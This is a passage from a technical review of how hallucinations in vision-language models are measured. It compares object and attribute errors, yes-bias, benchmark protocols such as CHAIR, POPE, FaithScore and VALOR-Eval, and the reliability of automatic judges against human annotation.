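| Image-based | mPLUG-Owl | 54.3% | 57.1% | 56.2% | 92% | 43% |

InstructBLIP and LLaVA were less accurate on attributes than on objects in every setting, by about 14 points with random sampling. Pham and Schott conclude that models hallucinate worse on attributes. But accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, accepting something false and rejecting something true. The accuracy, precision and recall that they report make it possible to separate them, shown here for random sampling:

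| Model | Present objects accepted | Absent objects accepted | True attributes accepted | False attributes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 91% | 19% | 59% | 14% |
| LLaVA | 92% | 31% | 67% | 34% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 99% | 87% | 52% | 38% |

InstructBLIP accepted false attributes slightly less often than absent objects. Its accuracy on attributes was lower because it rejected 41% of the true ones. The same calculation for all four sampling methods gives a lower false-positive rate for attributes than for objects in 11 of the 12 model-method combinations, with LLaVA under random sampling the exception. The results show that these models were worse at judging attributes, but not that they were more likely to accept false ones.

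Problems with the labels or the wording of the questions may explain some of the rejected attributes. In a sample conversation from Pham and Schott, the labels describe a fence as both iron and metal. The model answered that the fence was metal rather than iron, which counted as an error. The questions about materials are also worded awkwardly, as in "Is the fence of wooden material in the image?"

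### Why the yes-bias reversed

mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to 93% of the object questions with random sampling, but to only 45% of the attribute questions. When half of the claims are true, the share of "yes" answers is the average of the two acceptance rates:

$$\text{share of "yes"} = \frac{\text{true claims accepted} + \text{false claims accepted}}{2}$$

mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to nearly all claims about objects, accepting 99% of the true ones and 87% of the false ones. For attributes, it leaned slightly towards "no", accepting 52% of the true claims and 38% of the false ones. Its accuracy was a little higher on attributes, but both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the difference is weak evidence that it recognised attributes better.

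The other two models also answered "yes" less often to questions about attributes. Pham and Schott don't explain this pattern, but it shows that a model's yes-bias can vary with the type of question. A correction based on a model's answers about objects could make its answers about attributes worse.

Models don't always lean towards "no" on attribute questions. In the test with faces, all eight existing models that Tan and colleagues tried accepted more than half of the false claims when given only the original photograph. LLaVA-UHD accepted 93% of the true claims and 84% of the false ones. The two tests used different models, images and kinds of false attribute, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

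### Attributes borrowed from another object

The image-based questions test binding, which means assigning an attribute to the object that has it. A model that can detect green in a picture but can't identify which object is green will do well when the false colour is nowhere in the picture and badly when it belongs to the tree next to the road sign.

Pham and Schott describe this as the hardest setting for all three models, but their figures clearly support that only for InstructBLIP, which accepted 14% of the randomly chosen false attributes and 25% of the borrowed ones. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl already accepted more than a third of the random false attributes, so their rates hardly changed with the borrowed ones. LLaVA's accuracy on attributes was slightly lower in the frequency-based setting than in this one.

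A stricter version of the test takes the colour from another object of the same kind. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses rows of similar objects and questions such as "Is the middle car red?" Recognising that the picture contains a red car doesn't help, because the model has to know which car is red. The test also asks the reverse, such as where the red car is. It covers only the colours of objects and of upper-body clothing.

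### Attribute tests on newer models

Newer models still accept many false attributes. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published false-positive rates on questions based on VAW for two small models from 2025 and the older LLaVA-1.5.

| Model | Colour | Material | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.8% | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 31.6% | 19.5% | 25.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2% | 25.8% | 32.5% |

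All three models did worst on colour, which is surprising because colour seems easier to see than material. Vague colour names may explain part of this, since a model that calls a beige wall white may be no further from the truth than the label. Rates for materials varied widely between words. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's overall rate for materials was 15.7%, but Zhang and colleagues found rates of 44.4% for "rubber" and 41.9% for "paper".

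The yes-bias also depends on the attribute. About 44% of the colour claims were true, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B accepted 56% of the colour claims, a bias of 12 percentage points towards "yes". For materials, 40% of the claims were true and it accepted 38%, a very slight bias towards "no".

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares existence and attributes within one test. Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated on 14.0% of the questions about existence and 28.6% of those about attributes. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B had rates of 9.5% and 27.8%. The test mixes yes/no questions with open ones, and Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated on 23.4% of the yes/no questions and 39.3% of the open ones. Some of the gap between existence and attributes could come from this difference if one group has a larger share of open questions.

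Larger models show a similar gap when they have to compare several images. GPT-5 correctly answered 78.4% of Min and colleagues' questions about existence, but only 57.8% of those about attributes, 67.1% about position and 49.1% about counts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.4%, 57.9%, 66.6% and 57.5% respectively. The attribute scores may also reflect other errors. A typical question is whether any of the images contains a "red car", and a wrong "yes" could mean that the model reported a car that wasn't there, got a real car's colour wrong or confused one image with another.

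Chen, Hu and colleagues tested newer models on single images in March 2026. They generated pairs of pictures that differ in one detail, such as a yellow banana and a blue one, and asked the same yes/no question about both. They used 100 pairs for attributes, such as colour, material and physical state, and 100 for counts. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Attributes: unusual picture | Attributes: ordinary picture | Counts: unusual picture | Counts: ordinary picture |
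|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 83% | 96% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78% | 86% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 76% | 88% | 78% | 97% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71% | 89% | 76% | 99% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 70% | 86% | 80% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 86% | 61% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65% | 90% | 65% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 80% | 81% | 92% |

In the examples from Chen, Hu and colleagues, the question describes the ordinary version, so the right answer is "yes" for the ordinary picture and "no" for the unusual one. If all the questions follow this pattern, GPT-5.4 accepted 32% of the false attribute claims and 39% of the false counts. A model biased towards "yes" would then also do better on the ordinary pictures, even if it had no particular expectation about bananas. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results may reflect the opposite bias, since a model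 that readily answers "no" loses points on ordinary pictures and gains them on unusual ones.

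## Cases that fall between the two errors

*CDH-Bench* scores counts separately from attributes such as colour. Other tests treat a wrong count as an attribute error or group it with invented objects. The tests differ because some false claims resemble both errors. These claims involve misidentified objects, counts, attributes of absent objects, parts and worn items, and positions.

### A dog called a cat

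If a model describes the photograph of the dog and the umbrellas as "a cat lies under the table", it has mentioned an object that isn't there. But there is an animal under the table, and the model has given it the wrong name, which is a bit like getting its colour wrong. One could also count two mistakes, an invented cat and an omitted dog.

Most definitions treat a wrong label for a real object as an object hallucination. Jiang and colleagues include both this error and objects that the model made up entirely. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) and *RSHallu* (2026), which covers remote-sensing images, do the same. Zhou and colleagues instead treat a wrong label as an attribute error. Their dataset, UniHall, has an attribute error subtype called "category", and the example is a model that reports a dog when the image contains a cat.

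*Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also groups wrong names with wrong colours, because it sorts errors by the visual task that went wrong. Naming an object and naming its material are both classification, while reporting an object that doesn't exist is a failure of detection.

CHAIR counts the cat as hallucinated but does not count the missing dog. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pairs a version of CHAIR with a coverage score, which falls when a description leaves an object out. If the image contains a dog, a table and umbrellas, and the model mentions a cat, a table and umbrellas, CHAIR is 1 in 3 and coverage is 2 in 3. The mistake makes both scores worse, which is correct if the mistake is both an invention and an omission. But a model that left out the dog and described a cat in an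 empty corner would get the same two scores. To tell these models apart, a checker has to know which part of the image the word "cat" refers to, and neither score uses that information.

The choice also affects how the rest of the sentence is judged. "A brown cat lies under the table" gets the animal's colour, posture and position right but its species wrong. The sentence contains one false claim and three true ones if "cat" is treated as a wrong label, but if the cat is treated as an absent object, the other three claims describe something that isn't there.

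A model that calls a dog a cat has named an object that isn't in the photograph, so the misidentification literally fits the definition of an object hallucination. It is still worth counting separately, because the model has at least responded to something in the picture.

### Three umbrellas instead of two

If a description has three umbrellas when the image shows two, the category is still right, so CHAIR counts no error. The mistake is an attribute error if the number is treated as a property of the group, but the third umbrella is an object hallucination if each umbrella is treated as a separate object.

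Treating each umbrella as an object works less well when the model counts too few, because a model that reports exactly one umbrella has made a false claim without inventing anything. Treating the number as an attribute covers both overcounting and undercounting. Still, count and existence can't be fully separated, since "there is an umbrella" means that the number of umbrellas is at least one.

Papers differ in how they classify errors of count and position. *Woodpecker* (2023) presents a system that corrects models' descriptions and tests it on four sets of yes/no questions from MME, a general benchmark. The paper uses the questions on existence and count to measure object-level hallucination, and those on position and colour to measure attribute-level hallucination. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) and *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs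 with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) use the same grouping. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) describes all four sets as tests of object-related hallucination.

The gap between object and attribute scores depends on which group includes count. *RelCheck* (2026) gives the Woodpecker system 185.0 points for existence, 146.7 for count, 103.3 for position and 150.0 for colour, each out of 200. With count grouped under objects, the system gets 82.9% of the available points for objects and 63.3% for attributes, a gap of 19.6 percentage points. With count grouped under attributes, the same answers give 92.5% and 66.7%, a gap of 25.8 percentage points.

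### The position of a cat that isn't there

Claim 12 in the earlier example was that the nonexistent cat is in the corner. A researcher can leave this claim out, count it as false, or count it as not false.

| Treatment of claim 12 | Errors | Claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 6 | 11 | 54.5% |
| Count it as false | 7 | 12 | 58.3% |
| Count it as not false | 6 | 12 | 50.0% |

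The differences grow as the model says more about the cat. If a description has *e* errors among *n* claims that the image can settle, plus *k* claims about the attributes of absent objects, the three rates are

$$\frac{e}{n} \qquad \frac{e+k}{n+k} \qquad \frac{e}{n+k}$$

If the model had written "a small grey cat asleep in the corner", *k* would be 4 instead of 1. The rate would stay at 54.5% with those four claims left out, rise to 66.7% if they counted as false and fall to 40.0% if they counted as not false. Leaving them out avoids two problems: counting them as false penalises the model five times for inventing one cat, and counting them as not false rewards it for adding detail to an object it invented.

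Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, leave them out. Their dataset contains 155,953 texts, most of them with errors that GPT-4 inserted, and labels the individual words that are wrong. It has four types of error:

- **Object:** something that doesn't exist. Only its name gets a label.
- **Attribute:** a wrong property of a single object, such as its appearance, its place in the picture or what it is doing. The property and the object both get labels.
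- **Relationship:** a wrong interaction or relative position of two objects. Both objects and the words that connect them get labels.
- **Scene:** a wrong description of the weather, place or location, such as "sunny" or "office".

Under these rules, only "cat" is labeled in "a cat in the corner". In "a black dog", both "black" and "dog" are labeled, even though the photograph shows a dog. The number of labeled words can therefore differ from the number of false claims.

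Cho and colleagues skip questions about the attributes of a missing object because models contradict themselves. In one of their examples, a model answered that an image contained no car and then that the car was playing soccer.

Cho and colleagues score skipped questions in two ways. One version of their method drops them from the score, while the main version records a "no", which lowers the score just as a wrong colour would. They compared both versions with a third that asks every question, using the model PaLI to answer the questions and checking how often it agreed with people.

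| Treatment of questions about a missing object | Answers that match people's | Rank correlation with people's ratings of whole images |
|---|---|---|
| Record "no" | 73.8% | 0.571 |
| Drop them | 71.4% | 0.561 |
| Ask them anyway | 65.2% | 0.570 |

The choice made almost no difference to the ratings of whole images, but it mattered for individual answers. The small advantage of recording "no" may not carry over to descriptions of photographs, because Cho and colleagues were checking generated images against prompts. An image with no motorcycle fails to deliver the blue motorcycle that the prompt requested, but no one requested the cat in the corner that a description mentions.

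*FIHA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a harsher rule to test models that answer questions about photographs. If a model is wrong about whether an object exists, all its answers about that object's attributes and relations count as wrong too. A model that says there is no dog, but then correctly answers that the dog is brown, lying down and under the table, would get four errors instead of one. An attribute score that follows this rule partly measures whether the model recognises objects. Pham and Schott avoid this by asking about the attributes of objects that are in the image, whatever the model said about their existence.

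Jiang and colleagues put elaborate inventions in a separate category, event hallucination. Their example is an invented kangaroo that hops near some zebras and seems to be foraging. They used GPT-4 to classify the errors in models' descriptions of 5,000 COCO images, and found that events made up a larger share of the errors in descriptions of more than 20 tokens than in shorter ones. The category lets them count the kangaroo's behaviour as an error without calling it an attribute error. The drawback is that an invented kangaroo counts as an object hallucination if the model only names it and as an event hallucination if the model says what it is doing.

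### Saddles and glasses

If a model describes "a woman with glasses" and the image shows no glasses, it has named an absent object, misdescribed the woman's appearance, and claimed a relation between her and the glasses.

A caption's wording can determine whether a checker records an object error or an attribute error. "A horse with a saddle" and "a saddled horse" make the same claim, but the first names the saddle as an object and the second makes it part of the horse's description. Yan and colleagues extract objects and attributes from captions with a program that labels parts of speech, and they count numerals, adjectives and verbs as attributes. A program like this could easily treat "saddle" as an object and "saddled" as an attribute.

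Cho and colleagues count parts as objects. Of their 3,398 questions about objects, 647 concern parts, such as the back of a chair. PaLI agreed with people on 84.6% of the questions about parts, 82.6% of those about whole objects and 59.1% of those about materials. Similar scores are poor evidence that two kinds of claim belong together, because PaLI also agreed with people on 83.6% of the questions about colour, which is an attribute.

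Under the definitions in HalLoc, errors about worn items can be classified by checking whether the item appears anywhere in the image. If a description says a woman is wearing glasses and the image contains none, the model has hallucinated an object, and the claim that she is wearing them is not counted separately. If the glasses are on the table, the object exists but the relation is wrong.

The rule works less well for things that can't be separated from their owner. A beard could be an object that a man has or a feature of his face, so a checker has to decide in advance which to count it as. Some of these decisions follow by default from COCO's list of categories, which includes ties but not saddles, so CHAIR counts an invented tie and ignores an invented saddle.

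### Left of the picture or left of the table

A claim about position can involve one object, as in "the dog is on the left of the picture", or two, as in "the dog is to the left of the table". Park and colleagues count a door's place in the picture as an attribute and a mirror's place above a sink as a relationship. Jiang and colleagues also list position as an attribute and put spatial relations between objects in a separate category.

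Other researchers classify claims about position differently. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Atarashi and colleagues, 2025) classifies "person near the door" as an attribute claim. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) puts false positional relationships in a separate category of relational errors. Zhou and colleagues also have a category for relations, but they treat a false claim that a cup is on a table as an attribute error. In the MME subset, position counts as an attribute, although according to *RelCheck* its position questions test only left/right relations.

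It makes sense to separate relations from attributes. "The dog is under the table" and "the table is over the dog" state the same fact, but the first sounds like an attribute of the dog and the second like an attribute of the table. A relation also depends on two objects. If a model puts the dog next to a cat that doesn't exist, it adds a claim about the dog's position that can't be checked against the image, whereas a claim about the dog's place in the picture still can be.

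It is also unclear which category actions belong to. Park and colleagues treat "sleeping woman" as an attribute and "man holding an apple" as a relationship. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* counts actions as attributes but notes that errors in verbs could belong to either category. Sun and colleagues put unsupported claims about ongoing actions and perceived emotions in a third category.

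### Where published schemes put each kind of claim

The table shows how eight schemes classify the four main kinds of detail. "Not named" means the scheme's definition doesn't mention that kind of detail, although a general phrase may cover it.

| Scheme | Colour | Count | State or action | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, Wang and colleagues | attribute | attribute | attribute | only direct contact between objects, as a relation |
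| HalLoc, Park and colleagues | attribute | not named | attribute for a single object | attribute in the picture, relation between objects |
| Hal-Eval, Jiang and colleagues | attribute | not named | not named | attribute, but relation between objects |
| H-POPE, Pham and Schott | attribute | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| MIOH, Min and colleagues | attribute | separate task | not named | separate task, between objects |
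| MME subset, as in *Woodpecker* | attribute | object | not tested | attribute |
| UniHall, Zhou and colleagues | attribute | attribute | attribute | attribute |
| Survey, Chen and colleagues | attribute | object | attribute (posture) | object |

All eight schemes treat colour as an attribute, but they classify count and position differently. Two tests can also use the same category for different questions. AMBER tests whether a model can tell if two objects are in direct contact, which would not show whether it can distinguish a dog under a table from one next to it.

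The names of the categories are even less consistent. Min and colleagues use "object hallucination" for all four of their tasks, including the one on attributes. *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models* (2025) uses the same term for getting an object's colour, shape or size wrong. A paper that reports a reduction in "object hallucination" may therefore be about attribute errors.

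### Does the distinction hold up?

One could argue that these disagreements make the distinction unsound. If researchers can choose whether to classify a wrong count as an object hallucination or an attribute error, a finding that a model makes more attribute errors may depend on their choice rather than on the model.

This argument holds only if convention decides the disputed cases, which the table supports, and if those cases are common enough to change the conclusions. Of the 8,258 questions in the full set from Cho and colleagues, 647 are about parts, 190 are about counts and 1,808 are about spatial relations, which makes 32% in total. Ordinary descriptions may contain fewer such claims, because the researchers deliberately included 100 prompts that test counting and 100 that test relations.

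The distinction between object hallucinations and attribute errors can be useful without a sharp boundary. Describing a cat in an empty corner is clearly an object hallucination, and calling a brown dog black is clearly an attribute error. Researchers can state a rule for the cases in between and apply it to every model.

The reply needs its own premises. There have to be clear central cases, the rule has to be the same for all the models in a comparison, and the conclusion has to survive a change to another reasonable rule. Researchers can test the last of these by calculating the rates more than once. The description of the dog and the umbrellas gives these results:

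| Rule | False object claims | False attribute claims |
|---|---|---|
| Count and position are attributes, and the cat's position is left out | 1 of 4 (25.0%) | 5 of 7 (71.4%) |
| Same, but count goes with existence | 2 of 5 (40.0%) | 4 of 6 (66.7%) |
| Same as the first, but position relative to another object is a separate relation | 1 of 4 (25.0%) | 4 of 6 (66.7%) |
| Both of these changes | 2 of 5 (40.0%) | 3 of 5 (60.0%) |
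| Same as the first, but the cat's position is a false attribute | 1 of 4 (25.0%) | 6 of 8 (75.0%) |

The attribute error rate is higher than the object hallucination rate under every rule, but the gap ranges from 20 to 50 percentage points depending on the rule. The objection is therefore a good reason not to compare rates from papers that use different rules, but models can still be compared on a single test with a stated rule.

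## Why evaluation protocols cover different errors

*VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared nine earlier ways of measuring hallucination in vision-language models. Four covered only objects, and only two, AMBER and FaithScore, clearly covered attributes and relations as well. The main reason is that a program can check fairly reliably whether an object is in an image, but checking how a model describes that object requires better labels, better text analysis, or a judge that makes its own mistakes.

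### Why objects are easier to check

CHAIR and POPE treat an object as absent if it has no label, which is usually right. The same rule would fail badly for attributes, because even a large dataset such as VAW leaves most of an object's attributes unlabeled, so a model would lose points for many correct details.

Test designers therefore need separate labels for false attributes. For AMBER, Wang and colleagues had annotators record a wrong value next to the right one, such as "run" next to "lie" for a dog that is lying down. Qiu and colleagues wanted to select images by attribute from GQA, a heavily annotated collection, but it had too few attribute labels, so they used stock photographs and annotated them by hand. Their attribute set has 61 images and covers only colours and counts.

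Objects are also easier to find in the text than attributes. CHAIR looks up single words and ignores their context, which is usually enough for "dog" or "umbrella". But Wang and colleagues found that the "water" in "water bottle" could count as a hallucinated object, and that their noun-extraction software sometimes took the colour "orange" for the fruit. A correct description of an orange umbrella could therefore be counted as an error. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* excludes "orange" from its main results for this reason.

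A program that checks attributes has to find each attribute word and identify the object it describes. In "a black dog stands next to a wooden table", it has to attach "black" and "stands" to the dog and "wooden" to the table, which it can't do with just a list of synonyms.

A free description may also leave out the attributes that the annotators recorded. If the labels for a dog are "brown" and "lying" and the model writes "a small dog under a table", neither label can be used, and there is no label for "small". Wang and colleagues test objects with both free descriptions and yes/no questions, but they test attributes and relations only with yes/no questions because, they say, they could not guarantee that models would describe attributes usefully unless asked.

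Researchers also have a reason to keep using an established test. *Robustness of Internal Signals* compares methods that try to detect hallucinations from a model's internal workings. It includes models as recent as Qwen3.5-9B but still covers only objects, partly because objects have clearer labels and partly because the methods were designed to detect object hallucinations.

### How FaithScore works

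FaithScore is an early attempt to check everything a model claims about an image. Jing and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Split the answer at its punctuation marks and have ChatGPT label each piece as descriptive or analytical. "The image features a white bird" is descriptive. "Which is likely a swan" is analytical, and the later steps skip it.
2. Have ChatGPT break the descriptive pieces into single facts, sorted into objects, relations, colours, counts and other attributes.
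3. Show each fact and the image to a second vision-language model, which answers whether the fact is right.

The score is the share of facts that the second model accepts.

To test FaithScore, three people judged answers from LLaVA and InstructBLIP fact by fact, and each answer got a rating from 1 to 5 based on its share of false facts. FaithScore's correlation with these ratings was 0.48, while CHAIR's was 0.17 after Jing and colleagues reversed its sign so that higher meant better. CHAIR found an average of only 2.4 objects per answer to check, while the annotators found 11.3 facts.

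The comparison somewhat favours FaithScore. The annotators corrected ChatGPT's list of facts, so the human ratings follow the same scheme as the automatic score. CHAIR checks only objects, so it could hardly match ratings that also cover colours, counts and relations. But that narrow coverage is also a problem if the aim is to measure an answer's overall accuracy.

Each step adds some error. ChatGPT sorted 90.7% of the pieces correctly, and in a sample of 100 answers, about 2% of the facts it listed were not in the original text. LLaVA-1.5, the best judge for the third step, was right about 85% of the time. When Jing and colleagues gave it facts that people had corrected, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.58, so the judge probably causes more of the remaining disagreement than the first two steps do.

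A judge's mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose that a share *t* of a model's claims are true and that the judge is right with probability *a*, whether the claim is true or false. The measured share of true claims is then

$$\text{measured share} = t\,a + (1-t)(1-a)$$

The score counts the true claims that the judge accepts plus the false ones that it accepts by mistake. Human raters judged 77.1% of LLaVA's claims to be true. A judge that is right 85% of the time would give a score of 69.0%, close to the 70.0% that FaithScore reported. The score is therefore too low for a model that is mostly right, even when the judge errs at the same rate on true and false claims.

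LLaVA-1.5, which served as the judge, also scored highest of the six open models that Jing and colleagues tested. A model that misreads a picture when describing it may make the same mistake when checking the description, which would inflate its score. That can't fully explain LLaVA-1.5's result, because GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher with the same judge.

### How VALOR-Eval works

Qiu and colleagues have annotators list what is in each image, and use a language model only to compare texts. They use separate sets of images for objects, for colours and counts, and for relations, each with its own prompt. This avoids the problem that Wang and colleagues raised, because the model being tested is asked for the kind of detail that the annotators listed.

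GPT-4 then extracts the relevant items from the model's description, such as "(red, jacket)", and matches them with the annotators' list. It accepts different words for the same thing, so "plaid shirt" matches "checkered shirt". It also records broader matches, such as "red clothes" for a red dress. The two scores are

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{extracted items with an exact or broader match}}{\text{all extracted items}}$$

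$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{listed items with an exact match}}{\text{all listed items}}$$

A model can do well on faithfulness and badly on coverage, or the reverse. Emu2 had the highest object faithfulness of the ten models tested, 94.2%, but its coverage was only 14.1%. GPT-4V had the lowest object faithfulness, 61.6%, and the highest coverage, 38.8%.

All ten models were also less faithful about the attributes of people (clothing colours and the number of people) than about those of other things. GPT-4V scored 78.5% for things, which was higher than its object score, and 34.7% for people, which was much lower.

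On InstructBLIP's descriptions, faithfulness scores correlated strongly with people's judgments: 0.91 for objects, 0.98 and 0.99 for the two groups of attributes, and 0.92 for comparisons of size. The correlation was lowest for position, at 0.78, and Qiu and colleagues link this to longer and more complex descriptions.

The VALOR-Eval paper also compared its method with CHAIR on 20 COCO images relabelled by hand. Each method's score was the share of hallucinated objects it found, with a penalty for false alarms. On GPT-4V's descriptions, CHAIR scored 5.9% and VALOR-Eval scored 82.4%. These figures are based on few objects, but the gap was at least 60 percentage points for all three models. CHAIR misses any object outside its 80 categories, and more detailed descriptions name more of these objects.

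The correlations for VALOR-Eval and FaithScore are not comparable. In VALOR-Eval, GPT-4 only has to compare two pieces of text, which is easier than judging a fact against an image, as FaithScore does. But people have to annotate every image for VALOR-Eval, and its benchmark has only 211 images.

### How PROVE works

The PROVE test uses questions closer to those people might ask, such as "Describe the condition of the cargo carts." Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify*, built it from 5,000 images with human-written descriptions averaging 136 words.

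1. A language model turned each description into a scene graph, which is a structured list of the objects in the image, their attributes and the relations between them. The graphs have about 41 entries on average.
2. GPT-4o used the graph to write 10 to 15 questions with answers. For each one it also wrote a short program that looks up the answer in the graph.
3. The researchers ran the programs and threw out 18.3% of the questions because the program failed and 9.8% because it returned a different answer. Further filters removed about half of the rest and left 10,600 questions.
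4. The model being tested answers in its own words, and another language model breaks the answer into the same kind of entries as the graph.

The programs check only the questions. Prabhu and colleagues score an answer by measuring how similar its entries are to those in the graph. Helpfulness is the share of the correct answer's entries that the model gave, excluding those already stated in the question. Truthfulness is the share of the model's entries that match the graph or that a separate vision model finds in the image.

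The second check, by a vision model, is needed because even a 136-word description leaves things out. Without it, the truthfulness score was 15% too low on average, because correct details missing from the description counted as false. With it, the score was 11% too high, mainly because the vision model accepted false claims. Adding the check raised the score's correlation with people's ratings of truthfulness from 0.39 to 0.57.

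Some individual scores look generous. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 answered that the bricks at the bottom of a wall were white, when the reference answer was grey, and still got a truthfulness score of 86.4 out of 100. The average may therefore be a poor measure of how often a model gets a colour wrong.

Still, PROVE's scores matched human ratings more closely than scores from language models that simply graded the answers. Three such judges had correlations with human ratings of 0.20 to 0.32 for truthfulness and 0.41 to 0.58 for helpfulness, where PROVE reached 0.81. Part of the problem with these judges is again incomplete ground truth. Prabhu and colleagues describe a judge given only a caption saying that a picture shows four puppies on a light blue rug. When a model correctly answers that there are four labradoodle puppies, the judge gives it 1 out of 5 because the caption doesn't mention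 the breed.

### How much to trust a language-model judge

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) evaluated several benchmarks in *Measuring the Measurers*. They ran the benchmarks twice on 20 versions of nine open models, ran them again with reworded prompts, and compared the results with human evaluations. The table gives the correlations.

| Benchmark | What it uses | Repeated test | Reworded prompts | Human evaluation |
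|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | yes/no questions about objects | 0.9996 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, questions | yes/no questions, several error types | 0.9986 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, descriptions | a version of CHAIR | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | objects of any kind, found by a language model | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal | a language model grades the answer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | a language model grades the answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

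Yes/no questions came closest to human evaluation, which helps explain why they are popular, but they were also the least stable. Negating the POPE questions, which reversed the right answers, cut Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy from 79.1% to 50.0% because the model answered "no" to almost everything.

The two benchmarks that check only objects in descriptions agreed less with human evaluation. Yan and colleagues attribute this to other kinds of error, which people notice but the metrics don't count. Even so, agreement was 0.88 for AMBER's version of CHAIR, much higher than the 0.17 that Jing and colleagues report for CHAIR, but Yan and colleagues compared the average scores of whole models, while Jing and colleagues rated individual answers. A model that invents fewer objects may well make fewer errors overall, but the number of invented objects in one answer is a poor guide to its other errors.

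The grading benchmarks gave the least repeatable results, since the language model sometimes gave similar answers different grades. Yan and colleagues got better results in their own benchmark by giving the model a simpler task, in which it decides whether the main answer matches a reference and then counts any additional false claims. The benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.998 between repeated runs and 0.96 with human evaluation.

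Newer systems also check one claim at a time. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an object detector to check claims that something exists. No detector covers claims about attributes, so three large vision-language models vote on those, and GPT-5.2 makes the final decision. On image descriptions, the system judged 82.6% of the claims correctly. It caught 81% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 17% of the true ones.

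That false-alarm rate matters more as models improve. Suppose a description contains 100 claims and 5 are false. At the rates Yang and colleagues report, the judge would flag about 4 real errors and 16 correct claims. Ordinary claims may be easier to check than those in the benchmark, so these figures are probably too pessimistic. But a judge with these error rates can't measure a small number of hallucinations accurately unless the researcher corrects for its mistakes.

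### What people find when they mark the errors

Having people read descriptions and mark the errors is slow and expensive. Jing and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 213 seconds on each answer, while the automatic method took about 4 seconds. For *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), a professional firm charged 12 yuan to check an accurate long caption and 17 yuan to check one that contained errors.

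The annotators' instructions determine what the results can show. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) introduced M-HalDetect, a dataset of 16,000 descriptions that InstructBLIP wrote of 4,000 COCO images. Ten annotators marked parts of sentences as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure. Gunjal et al. found that about 30% of the text was hallucinated. The "inaccurate" label covers both absent objects and wrong descriptions of real ones, so annotators didn't have to decide which error a misnamed dog was, and the dataset can't show how common each error is.

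Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked people to correct the false parts of about 1,400 answers from a model called Muffin. The answers averaged 64 words and needed 2.65 corrections each. The corrections were of these types:

| Type of error | Share of corrections |
|---|---|
| Objects | 41.2% |
| Positions | 20.3% |
| Numbers | 16.5% |
| Attributes such as colour | 10.0% |
| Actions | 5.3% |
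| Other | 6.8% |

Object errors are the largest group, but even a perfect metric that checked only objects would miss 58.8% of all errors. Attribute errors make up 52.1% of the total if positions, numbers and actions count as attributes, and 10.0% if they don't.

Yu and colleagues also had people mark the errors that other models made on 146 prompts. GPT-4V made some error in 45.9% of its answers and an object error in 22.6%. About half of the faulty answers therefore had no object error, so even a perfect check for object errors would have missed them.

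These counts come from 2023, and the mix of errors seems to have changed since then. *HalDec-Bench* (2025) contains about 104,300 image-caption sentences that people labelled as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 made errors in 6.5% of its sentences, compared with 26.6% for the older ShareGPT captioner. Attribute errors were the most common type for many of the models.

This is more striking because the attribute category is narrow. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a later version, limits attributes to properties such as colour, size and action, and puts numbers, locations, directions and relations in separate categories. But its object category includes misidentification, such as calling a dog a cat. In Yu and colleagues' data, colour-like attributes and actions together made up only 15.3% of the errors. The two datasets use different images and units, so they can't show how much of the change comes from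 the models. But they suggest that a test limited to objects misses a larger share of the errors in recent captions than it did in 2023.

The mix of errors also depends on the type of image. *DetailVerifyBench* contains long captions by Gemini 3 Pro in which people marked the errors. The main problems were wrong spatial relations for film stills and posters, misread text for charts and screenshots, and wrong colours and misnamed things for nature photographs. Misread text is neither an object hallucination nor an attribute error in the usual sense, although *ZINA* and *HalDec-Bench* both have a category for it.

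Some published percentages of object and attribute errors don't measure how often models make each error. In OmniHallu, 35% of the hallucinations are about objects and 25% about attributes because Yang and colleagues chose those proportions. Park and colleagues' dataset has the same problem because GPT-4 inserted most of its errors.

### The same description under each protocol

The description of the dog and the umbrellas shows how much the choice of protocol matters. The table gives its score under each protocol, first as written and then with the mention of the cat removed. The shortened version reads: "A black dog stands next to a wooden table. There are three open red umbrellas."

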